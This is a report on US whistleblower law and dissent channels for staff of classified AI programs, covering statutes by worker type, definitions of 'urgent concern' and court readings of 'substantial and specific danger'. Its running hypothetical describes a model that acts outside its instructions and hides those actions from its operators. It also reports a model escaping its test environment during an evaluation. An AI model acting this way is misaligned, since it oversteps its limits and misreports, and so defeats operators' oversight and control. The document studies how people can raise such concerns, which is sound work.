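# Whistleblower and Dissent Channels for Staff of Classified AI Programs

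## What a classified AI program is and why its staff cannot simply speak out

A classified AI program is artificial intelligence work, run by a government or its contractors, whose details the law restricts to people with a security clearance and a need to know. Staff adapt commercial models, build new ones and test them before soldiers or intelligence analysts rely on them. Some will see dangers that outsiders cannot. When managers ignore a danger, the usual remedy is whistleblowing, which means reporting suspected wrongdoing or danger to someone with power to act on it. In most industries, a whistleblower whom officials ignore can still go to the public, but in classified work that is generally a crime, so the official channels have to work without that last resort. This section mainly describes United States law.

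### Secrecy and oversight

Officials classify information as Confidential, Secret or Top Secret according to the damage its release could do to national security. A security clearance is the government's decision that a person may see information up to one of those levels. The person must also have a "need to know", which means that whoever controls the information has judged that the person requires it for official work. Special access programs restrict access further, usually to a separate list of approved people, and the government keeps the existence of some programs secret. As a result, two engineers with the same clearance may be barred from discussing their work with each other.

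Oversight of classified programs also takes place within the classified system. An inspector general (IG) investigates wrongdoing inside a federal agency and reports to both the agency's head and Congress. The Pentagon has one, and the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community (ICIG) covers all 18 US intelligence elements. The Senate and House intelligence committees oversee intelligence activities and take classified evidence in closed sessions. The armed services committees oversee the rest of the military's work, including much of its AI.

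### Classified AI work in late 2026

The United States has announced no single state-run project to build artificial general intelligence. The Pentagon mostly buys AI from companies that also sell it to other customers. In July 2025, its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced awards worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, and described its approach as "commercial-first." Even the full amount is small compared with what these companies spend on their own models.

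According to DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* (2026), Anthropic was at first the only one of those four suppliers with models in the department's classified work, through a partnership with the software company Palantir. That arrangement broke down early in 2026 because Anthropic wanted contract terms against mass surveillance of US citizens and fully autonomous lethal weapons, while the Pentagon insisted on terms allowing "all lawful purposes." The Pentagon then designated the company a supply chain risk. On May 1, 2026, the department announced agreements with eight other companies, which the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists as SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle (the administration calls the Department of Defense the Department of War). The agreements cover networks at Impact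 Level 6, which handle secret data, and at Impact Level 7, which Breaking Defense (2026) described as a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems. It was unclear at the time whether all eight companies were already authorized to operate on those networks, and Pentagon spokespersons did not answer DefenseScoop's question about it.

By September the migration was about 90 percent complete, according to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research and engineering chief, quoted in Vincent (2026), *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. He called reliance on one model a mistake and said the main aim was to have several. The department's wish to switch between rival suppliers is close to the opposite of the Manhattan Project's approach.

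The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data* reports that the department was discussing secure data centers where copies of commercial models would learn from classified material, which they could previously only read. The article relays an MIT Technology Review report that cites a US defense official. Under the plan, the Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, and company staff would get in only rarely and with clearances. Those few people would know things about their employer's model that most of their colleagues could not.

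Classified testing creates a similar split. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on June 2, 2026. It gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for benchmarking the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models meet the threshold for "covered frontier models." Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Participation is voluntary, and the relevant section does not authorize compulsory licensing. But *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that about two weeks after the order, the administration imposed export controls on two Anthropic models because the company had refused to withdraw them, and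 fully lifted the controls on June 30. So the government can exert a good deal of control over a commercial model without owning it.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), also from June, sets the general policy for national security AI. Trump ordered agencies to speed up adoption, buy from multiple vendors and build partnerships with industry. Agencies may develop AI internally where commercial products don't meet their needs. He also required testing, and a classified annex within 90 days. The public text discusses the chain of command at length but doesn't mention inspectors general or staff who object to a decision. The annex or the agencies' own rules may fill that gap, but a designer of dissent channels should not assume so. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, dismissed the memorandum's language on constitutional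 rights and privacy as lip service in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026).

The largest step toward state ownership so far is a budget request. In its *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026), the Department of War asked Congress for $46.0 billion for "Sovereign AI Infrastructure." The description mostly covers government-owned computing, including regional centers that would support "a strategic training core," with some facilities that contractors would own and operate. The document also lists $2.4 billion for "AI-Enabled Deterrence," whose details are classified. Congress has not enacted any of this funding. The administration wanted to pass it through reconciliation, which lets the Senate approve certain budget measures by simple majority, but MeriTalk reported that House appropriators called that strategy "risky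 and uncoordinated." If Congress funded the whole request, the government would own many processors and data centers, but under present policy the frontier models run on them would still come mostly from companies.

For staff, this arrangement has two consequences. Many of the people who know most about the models work for contractors, and the law does not treat a contractor's employee and a civil servant alike. And outsiders know little about the programs, so a member of staff cannot count on anyone else to notice a problem. Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) complained in a July letter to the defense secretary that, despite earlier requests from Congress, his department had disclosed almost nothing about the May contracts beyond the phrase "lawful operational use." The Pentagon's wish for a tool with "minimal refusal rates" became public only because The Intercept sued for records, as Biddle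 (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, reported. Even the names of those in charge have become harder to find. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, found in November that the CDAO, now the Super Intelligence Office, listed two officials on its website and no others. Its spokespersons would not confirm who ran the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's flagship AI platform for command and intelligence. (The new name follows a September order that federal agencies call AI "super intelligence"; it marks no technical milestone.)

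### Why the usual exits close

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence." As Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) summarize it in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, the letter complained that broad confidentiality agreements stopped the signatories from voicing their concerns. It also complained that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help, because they protect people who report violations and the risks were not yet illegal. One signatory, Daniel Kokotajlo, had risked losing nearly $2 million of vested OpenAI equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

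The signatories accepted that staff should first use an anonymous process for reaching the board, regulators and an independent expert body, once such a process existed. Until then, they argued, employees should stay free to warn the public. They assumed that the obstacle was a contract. A company can waive a contract or find it too embarrassing to use because of bad publicity, and a court can refuse to enforce it.

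An employee in a classified program owes a duty of secrecy to the government, and the employer cannot waive that duty. Anyone who receives a clearance signs a nondisclosure agreement that continues after the job ends. The Espionage Act makes it a crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison, to willfully give national defense information to someone not entitled to receive it. The Act has no exception for disclosures in the public interest.

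Those rules restrict the options that a private researcher would have. A cleared employee may resign and say so publicly, but cannot give the reason if it is classified. Resignation also ends the employee's access to the evidence. An open letter needs signatories who know the same facts, but colleagues outside the program may lack the need to know, so asking them to sign could be an unlawful disclosure. A letter vague enough to be safe would give readers little reason to believe it. Telling a reporter is punishable under the Espionage Act. Even getting legal advice is hard, because the employee cannot describe the problem to a lawyer who has no clearance.

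Some facts about a classified program are unclassified, and staff remain free to discuss them. Anthropic, for example, could fight the Pentagon in open court over contract terms. But it is not always clear which facts are classified, and an individual who guesses wrong carries the whole risk. Lawrence (2026), in *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*, reported on a Pentagon memo that blamed outdated classification and declassification procedures for "dysfunction." Facts that are harmless separately can also be classified in combination.

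Staff can still report concerns to people who may lawfully hear the secret. A clause in the standard nondisclosure form, SF 312, preserves existing statutory rights to report to Congress and to an inspector general. The conditions on those rights depend heavily on the kind of concern the employee has.

### A broken law, a danger, a disagreement

If an agency runs an AI system over Americans' private data without legal authority, or a contractor falsifies test results to get paid, somebody has broken the law. An inspector general's office is the natural place to report this, because investigating such conduct is its core work and its investigators can demand documents. If the problem is serious and involves an intelligence activity, the Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998 (ICWPA) also provides a procedure for taking it to the congressional intelligence committees.

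Many of the worries particular to advanced AI involve no violation, since a model may be able to do something alarming without any statute forbidding its deployment. Sayidali and colleagues cite a recent incident in which an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They argue that if an employee had foreseen this and warned a government body, it is unclear whether current law would have protected that person. Federal law does have a category that fits, a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, which the Whistleblower Protection Act applies to government employees. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a pending Senate bill, would use a similar test for AI workers. An employee with this kind of concern should also go to an inspector general, but has more to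 prove: how the harm would come about, how bad it would be and how likely it is. Whether the report is then protected from reprisal depends on which statute covers the job.

Some concerns are technical disagreements. An engineer thinks that 200 test runs are too few, or that a monitoring tool will miss too much, and a manager who has read the same data disagrees. Nobody has done anything wrong, and the danger may or may not be real. Inspectors general are badly placed to settle this because they investigate conduct, and few have staff who can judge an argument about evaluation methods. A complaint to them also makes a colleague a suspect, which will deter many engineers. The better tool is a dissent channel, an internal procedure that lets staff record a disagreement without alleging wrongdoing and requires someone to give a reasoned answer.

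A concern can move from one of these categories to another. If a manager responds to a dissent by deleting the test data, the employee may have a violation to report. A hunch may become evidence of a specific danger after more testing. Staff therefore need, before the model goes into use, a way to change channels without starting again.

### The evaluator's case

The following sections use a hypothetical case. An evaluator with the required security clearance works for an AI company that holds a Pentagon contract. The company has adapted one of its models for a classified network, and the evaluator tests it there. In some tests, the model takes actions outside its instructions and then omits them when it reports to its operators. The evaluator writes a report on this behavior. The program manager, a government official, reads it and orders the model into service anyway. The test records and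 the model's intended mission are both classified.

The evaluator knows of no statute that forbids the order. The manager may believe that the tests were artificial and that the behavior would not recur in the field, which would make this a technical disagreement. If the hidden actions could plausibly get people killed on the intended mission, it looks more like a substantial and specific danger. If the contract required the model to pass these tests and someone certified that it had, that person may have broken the law. The evaluator cannot tell which of these applies without knowing the contract and the mission, and may not have the need to know required for access to either one.

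The evaluator also cannot count on the employer for support. In NSPM-11, Trump directed agencies to terminate contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that show a repeated pattern of conduct inconsistent with his policy, and every supplier has seen what happened to Anthropic. One employee's safety report falls far short of such a pattern, but a company's lawyers may still prefer not to take the risk.

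The evaluator can cite the same memorandum in a report. It requires agencies to assure that the AI they adopt is designed to be "controllable," a term whose definition includes the ability to monitor a system's operation and correct it. A model that conceals what it has done undermines that ability. But the evaluator cannot sue to have the standard applied, because the memorandum creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government in court.

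## Which law protects which worker

The US Congress wrote separate whistleblower statutes for civil servants, soldiers, intelligence officers and contractors, so two people who test the same model can have different rights. Which statute applies depends on who employs the worker and which agency runs or pays for the program. Contractor staff may struggle to identify the agency because they may never see the contract.

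All the main statutes protect reports of lawbreaking and of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. They differ mostly in who may receive the report and who can act if the employer retaliates.

| Worker | Statute | Who may receive the report | Who enforces the ban on reprisal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence agency employee | 50 U.S.C. 3234 | Director of National Intelligence; ICIG; the agency's head or IG; a congressional intelligence committee or one of its members | The agency's IG, then possibly a panel chaired by the ICIG; the agency head decides on the remedy |
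| Other federal civilian | Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 (5 U.S.C. 2302) | Unclassified matters: almost anyone. Classified matters: an IG, the Office of Special Counsel, an official the agency head names, and in some cases Congress | Office of Special Counsel and Merit Systems Protection Board, then a federal appeals court |
| Service member | 10 U.S.C. 1034 | A member of Congress; an IG; the chain of command; military investigators and auditors | Pentagon or service IG; boards that correct military records |
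| Intelligence contractor's employee | 50 U.S.C. 3234, as amended in 2018 | As for intelligence employees, with the contracting agency in place of the employer | IGs, under procedures for which the President is responsible |
| Defense or NASA contractor's employee | 10 U.S.C. 4701 | A member of Congress or a committee's representative; an IG; the Government Accountability Office; officials who oversee the contract; law enforcement; a court; the company's own compliance staff | The agency's IG and head, then a federal district court |
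| Other federal contractor's employee | 41 U.S.C. 4712 | As for defense contractors | The agency's IG and head, then a federal district court |
| Energy Department laboratory staff (mostly contractors' employees) | 41 U.S.C. 4712; also the department's own rule, 10 CFR Part 708, and 42 U.S.C. 5851 for nuclear safety | As for other contractors; Part 708 also covers reports to any Energy Department official | As for other contractors; the department's Office of Hearings and Appeals under Part 708; the Labor Department for nuclear safety |

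The Office of Special Counsel is an independent agency that investigates reprisals against federal employees, and the Merit Systems Protection Board is the tribunal that hears their cases. The Office is unrelated to the special counsels who prosecute politicians.

A worker who picks a lawful recipient must still deliver the classified parts of a disclosure lawfully, because being a lawful recipient doesn't entitle someone to hear every secret. Separate rules also apply to reprisals against a worker's security clearance.

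### The intelligence exclusion

Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) notes that the 1989 Act covers most of the civil service. However, the Act's definition of "agency" excludes by name the CIA, the NSA, the FBI, the Defense Intelligence Agency, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, the National Reconnaissance Office and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. It also lets the president exclude any other agency or unit whose principal function is foreign intelligence or counterintelligence. The president must do so before the personnel action in dispute, so an administration cannot fire a whistleblower and then exclude her office to defeat the claim.

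The 1989 Act excludes employees based on their agency and its function, so secrecy alone does not remove its protection. The Act expressly protects employees who give classified information to an inspector general or the Special Counsel. It also protects some classified disclosures to Congress, provided that an agency outside the intelligence community classified the material and the disclosure reveals no intelligence sources or methods. A civilian in the Pentagon's Super Intelligence Office who works on a secret network every day would therefore normally keep the Act's protection. *Intelligence Community Whistleblower Provisions* (DeVine, 2024), a history written for the Congressional Research Service, describes the Act as applying solely to employees outside the intelligence community "who work in an unclassified environment," but the last part of that description is too narrow.

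Employees of the excluded agencies got protection much later. The ICWPA gave them a route to Congress in 1998 but, as DeVine recounts, contained no specific protection against reprisal. President Obama issued the first such protections in October 2012 through Presidential Policy Directive 19 (PPD-19), and Congress turned them into a statute, 50 U.S.C. 3234, in July 2014. That statute also covers units that a president excludes from the 1989 Act, so their staff keep some protection but lose access to the Special Counsel and the Merit Systems Protection Board. Under PPD-19, an agency head must "carefully consider" an inspector general's recommendation but may reject it. The FBI is outside 50 U.S.C. 3234 as well, and its employees have a separate statute.

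### How the program's home changes the answer

Within the Pentagon, the law that protects civilians and contractors' employees depends on the agency. In its ordinary offices, the 1989 Act covers civilians and 10 U.S.C. 4701 covers contractors' employees. In the four defense intelligence agencies (the NSA, the Defense Intelligence Agency, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency and the National Reconnaissance Office), 50 U.S.C. 3234 covers both groups instead. A reorganization can therefore change people's rights without changing their work. In 2023, for example, the Pentagon transferred much of Project Maven, its program for analyzing drone imagery with AI, to the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. Civilians who became that agency's employees would have lost the protection of the 1989 Act and come under 50 U.S.C. 3234. Soldiers keep the protection of 10 U.S.C. 1034 wherever the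 military assigns them, although DeVine points out that this statute, unlike the ICWPA, sets out no process for protecting classified information in a report.

In the Energy Department, most laboratory scientists work for the universities and companies that run the laboratories under contract. They have more possible forums than anyone else in the table, but they must choose carefully because filing a claim in one can close off another. The 1989 Act covers the department's federal staff, with a possible exception for its intelligence office. That office belongs to the intelligence community, but Congress did not name it in the Act's exclusion, so whether the Act covers its employees depends on whether a president has made a determination about the office. A laboratory scientist doing that office's work could have even less protection. 41 U.S.C. 4712 excludes contractors' disclosures about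 intelligence work, and 50 U.S.C. 3234 covers only the contractors of agencies that Congress named or a president designated, so without a designation, neither statute might apply.

The Commerce Department has no intelligence element, and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests commercial models. The 1989 Act would cover civilian employees on a project there, and 41 U.S.C. 4712 would cover contractors' employees. But the NSA also has a role in the classified testing of frontier models. If Commerce and NSA staff examined the same model and reached the same alarming conclusion, only the Commerce staff could take a reprisal claim to the Special Counsel.

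A new body, such as a national AI laboratory, would start with ordinary coverage if Congress or the president set it up as a normal executive agency. The president could later determine that its principal function was foreign intelligence, which would remove its employees from the 1989 Act. That description would be a stretch for a laboratory that trained general-purpose models, but would better fit a unit that used them to analyze intercepts. The president could also designate the body as an element of the intelligence community, as could the Director of National Intelligence and the head of its parent department jointly. That designation would trigger the exclusions in the contractor statutes. Anyone drafting the body's charter should ask Congress to settle coverage for both employees and contractors in the founding law.

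### Contractors and the Snowden argument

Intelligence contractors waited longest for protection. They could use the 1998 reporting procedure, but neither PPD-19 nor the job protections of 2014 mentioned them. An intelligence community directive, first signed in 2014 and updated in 2016, barred agencies from taking away a contractor's clearance as punishment for a report, but it did not stop companies from firing contractors who made reports.

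Edward Snowden was working at the NSA for the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton when he gave classified documents to journalists in 2013. He claimed that official channels did not protect contractors' employees like him. That August, President Obama said that he had signed an order protecting intelligence whistleblowers before Snowden leaked the documents, and that Snowden could have used other avenues. In 2016, the House intelligence committee reported that it had found no evidence that Snowden had taken his concerns to any oversight official.

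DeVine's history supports much of Snowden's legal claim, because the order Obama cited did not mention contractors. But Snowden did have a lawful route to an inspector general and from there to the intelligence committees, though without specific protection from reprisal for using it. Better protection would not have covered what he did, because none of these laws protects giving classified documents to the press.

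Congress extended protection against reprisals to employees of intelligence contractors on January 19, 2018, more than four years after the leak, in section 110 of a law that renewed surveillance powers. 50 U.S.C. 3234 now bans reprisals against these employees for making protected disclosures. Unlike the law covering other contractors' employees, it does not let them sue.

### What the 2026 contractors bill would change

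The two general contractor statutes protect workers fairly well outside intelligence work. As National Law Review's *EO 14438 Raises Whistleblower Retaliation Risks for Federal Contractors* (2026) explains, an employee generally has three years to complain to the agency's inspector general and may later sue in federal district court, where she can request a jury. A court can order reinstatement, back pay and attorneys' fees. An employer cannot make staff waive these rights.

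Both statutes, however, exclude elements of the intelligence community. When a company works for one of those elements, they also exclude disclosures by the company's staff that relate to the element's activities or arose from work for it. Under both statutes, a company normally can't excuse a reprisal by pointing out that a government official requested it, but it may have a defense if the official issued a mandatory order and had the legal authority to do so.

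The Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act would remove that defense by denying officials any authority to request a reprisal. Agency heads could propose discipline for officials who requested one. The bill would also protect staff who refuse an order to break a law related to the contract and override arbitration agreements that employees signed before a dispute arose. Senator Gary Peters, its sponsor, told the Senate that loopholes had let officials retaliate with "absolutely no accountability" (Congressional Record, 2026). The bill would not change the wording on substantial and specific dangers.

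Whether the bill covers intelligence contractors depends on the version. The Senate passed S. 874 on April 29, 2026, and then a nearly identical bill, S. 4631, on May 21, whose text appears in congress.wiki's *Record* (2026). (One difference, apparently a drafting repair, is the number of a paragraph that the bill replaces in the defense statute.) Both Senate bills delete the intelligence exclusions. They also add intelligence elements to the definition of a "protected individual," although the wording awkwardly lists an intelligence agency as a type of contractor or grantee, next to state governments. Most of the change in coverage would probably come from deleting the exclusions, which would allow an intelligence contractor's employee to go to court.

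The House version, H.R. 5578, would not do this. The text the House passed on July 20 (Congressional Record, 2026) keeps both exclusions and never mentions intelligence elements. The National Whistleblower Center, an advocacy group that supports the legislation, claimed in *House Passes Strong Whistleblower Protections for Government Contractors* (2026) that both chambers' bills protect intelligence contractors. The House bill does not cover them, as FEDmanager's *Congress Approves Expanded Whistleblower Protections for Federal Contractors* reports.

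Neither version is law. BillTrack50 lists S. 4631 as held at the House desk since the day the Senate passed it. The Senate put the House's *Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act of 2026* (U.S. Congress, 2026) on its calendar on July 21, and in late November the National Law Review still described the intelligence exclusion as current law. Both bills will lapse if the two chambers don't agree on one text before the new Congress convenes on January 3, 2027. The dispute over the intelligence exclusion matters more to staff of classified programs than anything the two versions share.

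Executive Order 14438, which President Trump signed on November 20, 2026, requires contractors to notify the White House and their contracting agency immediately of congressional requests about their work with the executive branch. They must also withhold whatever either one calls privileged, and a company that disobeys could lose its contracts. The order does not mention individual employees and cannot override the whistleblower statutes. But a company worried about its contracts might route all contact with Congress through its lawyers, and the National Law Review warns that such a policy, if carelessly drafted, could unlawfully restrict staff. No court has decided whether an instruction under the order could count as the kind of mandatory directive that excuses a reprisal.

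Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, called the order "clearly unconstitutional" in FedScoop's *Government contractors must alert White House of congressional requests, order says*. She also noted that whistleblower law does not protect a company from losing its contracts for answering a committee. An employee who reports to Congress therefore has statutory protection that her employer lacks, which gives the employer a motive to keep her quiet.

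### Policy-related posts in the civil service

In February 2026, the Office of Personnel Management, which sets civil service rules, issued a final rule creating Schedule Policy/Career, a category for career federal civilian posts that the government considers policy-influencing. Employees whom the president moves into this category lose the right to appeal a dismissal to the Merit Systems Protection Board. The administration expected the category to include about 50,000 people.

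Career staff covered by the 2026 rule lose the usual enforcement of whistleblower law. The 1989 Act has long excluded posts of a "confidential, policy-determining, policy-making, or policy-advocating character," a description that used to mean political appointees. The 2026 rule applies it to career staff as well. Agencies must still adopt internal rules against the same kinds of reprisal, but each agency handles complaints against itself instead of the Office of Special Counsel handling them.

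The president has to decide which posts go into the new schedule, so the rule does not move any by itself. An engineer who only runs tests is not an obvious candidate, but one who writes the standards that determine whether a model goes into service could be moved, and she is also likely to have the most important objections. Nothing changes for contractors or for employees of the excluded intelligence agencies, who already lacked the Special Counsel's protection. In an ordinary civilian AI office, though, a dissent channel that relies on the Special Counsel could stop working for senior technical staff, so whoever designs one should find out which posts are on the list.

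### Where the evaluator stands

The evaluator works for a company with a Pentagon contract, so the law that protects her is probably 10 U.S.C. 4701. She can report to the Pentagon's inspector general or a member of Congress, among others, and if the company fires her for it, she can eventually sue. She may also be able to report to the program manager, because the statute's list of recipients includes Pentagon employees responsible for overseeing or managing the contract. If so, her test report could already be a protected disclosure, provided she reasonably believed that it showed a danger or a violation. But a report that only describes the model's behavior is poor evidence of that belief. If she thinks people could die, she should say so in writing and explain why.

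This assumes that an ordinary Pentagon office signed the contract. If the NSA signed it, 50 U.S.C. 3234 protects her instead. She may still report to inspectors general, but in Congress she may report only to the intelligence committees and their members, and she cannot sue. If her company serves both kinds of customer, its lawyers could argue that her disclosure relates to an intelligence agency's activity even though she found the problem on another contract. Before she reports, she should ask the company's contracts staff which agency is the customer.

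She is also vulnerable because the program manager has influence over her employer. If he orders the company to take her off the project, it may argue that it had no choice. Either version of the contractors bill would remove that argument.

Suppose that the Super Intelligence Office hires her as a civil servant to run the same tests. She can now go to the Office of Special Counsel, which can investigate and ask the Merit Systems Protection Board to halt a dismissal in the meantime. She no longer has to connect a violation of law to a contract, and the law already protects her if she refuses an illegal order. But she loses the jury trial she could have had as a contractor's employee, and any protection under state laws that cover AI companies' staff, such as California's SB 53. Peters's statement to the Senate that contractors have weaker protection than federal employees is therefore only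 partly true for her. If the president puts her new post in Schedule Policy/Career, it is no longer true in most respects.

If the NSA hires her instead, she loses the right to sue without gaining access to the Office of Special Counsel. An inspector general can investigate a reprisal and recommend that the agency reinstate her, but the head of the agency can refuse.

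## Deciding whether an AI safety concern can be reported

A worker covered by a whistleblower statute can still lose its protection if the statute doesn't protect reports of her kind of concern. Staff of intelligence agencies and their contractors need an "urgent concern" to use the ICWPA's route to the congressional intelligence committees. To be protected from reprisal, they generally need a concern on a different and wider list, which includes lawbreaking and substantial and specific danger. A concern can meet one requirement without meeting the other. Inspectors general also investigate complaints that are not urgent, so a worker whose concern isn't "urgent" may still have good reason to report it.

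### What makes a concern "urgent"

The U.S. Code's *Inspector General of the Intelligence Community* (50 U.S.C. 3033) defines "urgent concern." Most AI safety concerns would have to fit its main category, a "serious or flagrant problem, abuse, violation of law or Executive order, or deficiency" in the funding, administration or operation of a federal intelligence activity. The problem must be "a matter of national security" and must not be "a difference of opinion concerning public policy matters." One of two narrower categories covers lying to Congress about an intelligence activity or willfully withholding a material fact about it from Congress. The other covers reprisal against someone who reported an urgent concern.

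Congress defined neither "serious" nor "flagrant," but it joined them with "or," so a problem can be serious even if nobody has behaved outrageously, such as when a monitoring tool silently stops recording. The words "problem" and "deficiency" matter most for AI because neither requires anyone to have broken a law. The category mentions executive orders but not presidential memoranda, so ignoring the testing requirement in NSPM-11 would not in itself be a listed violation. The missing tests could still be a serious deficiency.

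"Intelligence activity" is the phrase most likely to exclude staff of a classified AI program. A model that sorts intercepted messages is clearly part of an intelligence activity, while one that schedules aircraft maintenance is not, even if it runs on a highly classified network. Many military systems are harder to place, such as a targeting tool that relies on satellite imagery. Someone reporting a problem with such a system should explain which intelligence function it serves, because its classification alone won't show that it is part of an intelligence activity.

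The reporter must also be eligible to use the procedure, which is open to employees of intelligence agencies, people assigned to them and employees of their contractors. In 2024, Congress added former employees who report concerns from their time in the job, as the current text in PolicyRisk's *Inspector General of the Intelligence Community* shows. An evaluator who has resigned in protest can therefore still use the procedure.

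The phrase "a matter of national security" could describe either the problem or the intelligence activity. It makes more sense applied to the problem, because the same sentence goes on to exclude differences of opinion about policy, and an activity can't be a difference of opinion. Staff of a classified AI program should rarely have trouble meeting this condition. A defect in a model that analysts rely on should meet it, though a dispute over an office's travel budget might not.

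The policy exclusion is harder to apply. Whether the military should use AI to choose targets is a question of public policy, but whether a particular model hid its actions from its operators is a question of fact, even if two engineers answer it differently. A manager's decision to accept the risk and deploy the model involves both policy and fact. In practice, the inspector general handling the complaint decides how broad the exclusion is, because the statute gives inspectors general sole authority within the executive branch to decide what is urgent and rules out judicial review.

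### What Congress removed in the 2023 amendment

The definition used to be narrower. A complaint had to involve classified information, and a complaint to the ICIG also had to concern an activity "within the responsibility and authority of the Director of National Intelligence." Congress deleted both conditions in the intelligence authorization act for fiscal 2023, which became law in December 2022. The change came from the Senate. The House bill had no comparable provision, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2023 Intelligence Authorization Act* (2022).

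Deleting the classified-information condition helps people who work with commercial models. For example, outside researchers might publish a method for making a widely used model ignore its instructions, and an intelligence agency might keep using that model without a fix. Because the flaw is public, an official could have argued under the old wording that a complaint involved nothing classified, but that argument no longer works. Removing the condition about the Director's authority, which had caused trouble in the 2019 dispute over a complaint about President Trump, lets the ICIG accept urgent concerns about intelligence work that the Director does not control.

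Congress kept the words "intelligence activity" when it amended the law, so DeVine goes too far in describing the result as letting staff report on activities important to national security generally. The amendment also left the ICIG's ordinary investigative power unchanged. The office may investigate a complaint from anyone about lawbreaking, mismanagement or a substantial and specific danger, but only if the activity falls within the Director's responsibilities.

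Anyone who looks up the law may find the old definition. Reports to the Pentagon's inspector general come under a different section, 5 U.S.C. 416, *Additional provisions with respect to Inspectors General of the intelligence community*, which still has the phrase "involving classified information." Congress amended the provision on December 23, 2022, but four days later repealed and reenacted it using the text from October 2021. The editorial notes in PolicyRisk's September 2026 copy of the section list the amendment as "not shown in text." DeVine treats the definitions in all the statutes as substantively the same. Agencies should give staff the amended wording and explain the discrepancy. Otherwise, an engineer worried about an unclassified model may conclude that she cannot report her concern.

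### The wider list that earns protection

Reprisal protection covers reports of five kinds of wrongdoing or danger: violations of law, mismanagement, gross waste of funds, abuse of authority, and substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. The concern does not have to be urgent, and only the rules about who is covered require a connection to intelligence.

PPD-19 and the statute that followed it protect different disclosures. The directive, the White House's *Protecting Whistleblowers with Access to Classified Information* (2012), begins by stating that staff can report "waste, fraud, and abuse," but its protected list is broader. According to a summary by the Pentagon inspector general's office (DoD OIG), the list includes violations of "any law, rule, or regulation" and "gross mismanagement." For agency employees, 50 U.S.C. 3234, as reproduced in *Whistleblowing Statutory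 Protections* by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), instead covers violations of "any Federal law, rule, or regulation" and "mismanagement," which need not be gross. The statute is therefore broader on mismanagement but narrower on lawbreaking, since a breach of a state AI law might not count.

Contractors' employees face a stricter standard. Under the U.S. Code's *Prohibited personnel practices in the intelligence community*, they must reasonably believe that they have evidence of *gross* mismanagement. If an NSA employee and a contractor's employee reported the same careless deployment or poorly run test program, the law might protect only the NSA employee.

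For agency employees, 50 U.S.C. 3234 separately protects lawful disclosures that comply with the urgent-concern procedure, so an employee who follows the procedure may not also have to show that her concern is on the list. It is unclear whether she keeps that protection if the inspector general later decides that the concern was never urgent.

Danger is the most important item on the list for AI, because it can apply even when no one has broken a rule or managed badly. Judges have also explained it in the most detail of any item.

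### How courts read "substantial and specific danger"

The leading case concerns police staffing. In 2003, when Teresa Chambers was chief of the United States Park Police, the White House budget office decided not to seek more money for her force. She told a *Washington Post* reporter and a congressional staffer that she had too few officers and that the public was at risk. The Interior Department dismissed her the following year. The Merit Systems Protection Board upheld the dismissal, reasoning that she had merely disagreed with a policy whose merits reasonable people could debate.

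The Federal Circuit rejected that reasoning in *Chambers v. Department of Interior* (2008). The "debatable among reasonable people" standard applies to gross mismanagement, where an employee must show that a lawful policy was indefensible, but Congress listed danger as a separate category. An employee who criticizes a policy may also be disclosing a danger that results from it, and the Board had to judge that part of her statement under that separate category.

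The judges then set out three factors. The first two, how likely the harm is and how soon it could occur, bear on whether the danger is specific. The judges wrote that reporting a danger that could cause harm only under "speculative or improbable conditions" should not be protected. Harm in the near future also counts for much more than harm in the distant future. The third factor, the nature of the harm, determines whether the danger is substantial. The court also quoted an illustration from a 1978 Senate report, in which an Environmental Protection Agency employee who complains that the agency does too little for the environment is not protected, but a nuclear regulator's engineer who reports that a reactor's cooling system is inadequate is protected.

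The Federal Circuit heard the case again two years later, and *Chambers v. Department of Interior* (2010) shows how much depends on phrasing. Chambers had said that traffic accidents had increased on a parkway that now often had two officers on patrol instead of the recommended four. The court held that the law protected this statement because it identified a place, a cause and a harm that had already happened. The law did not protect her disclosure that she had asked for $8 million more for the next year. She argued that the shortage of money was the root of the danger, but she had not connected the figure to any specific harm. A person writing about a classified program should take care with budget details and other background, since a valid warning elsewhere in the report will not necessarily protect those details.

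An employee does not have to be right about the concern. The court asked whether a disinterested observer, knowing what the employee knew or could readily find out, could reasonably reach the same conclusion. It counted Chambers's expertise in public safety in her favor, so expertise in AI testing may also help an employee's case.

The harm also doesn't need to have happened yet. Of the earlier decisions that the Federal Circuit cited with approval, the closest to AI is probably one about a body armor designer. He warned that real mines were far more powerful than the threat he had been told to design for, so soldiers wearing the armor could be killed or maimed. In another, an employee of an agency that transported nuclear weapons objected to giving safety management to people without the right training. She gave enough detail for the Board to hear her case, but that was not a final ruling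 in her favor.

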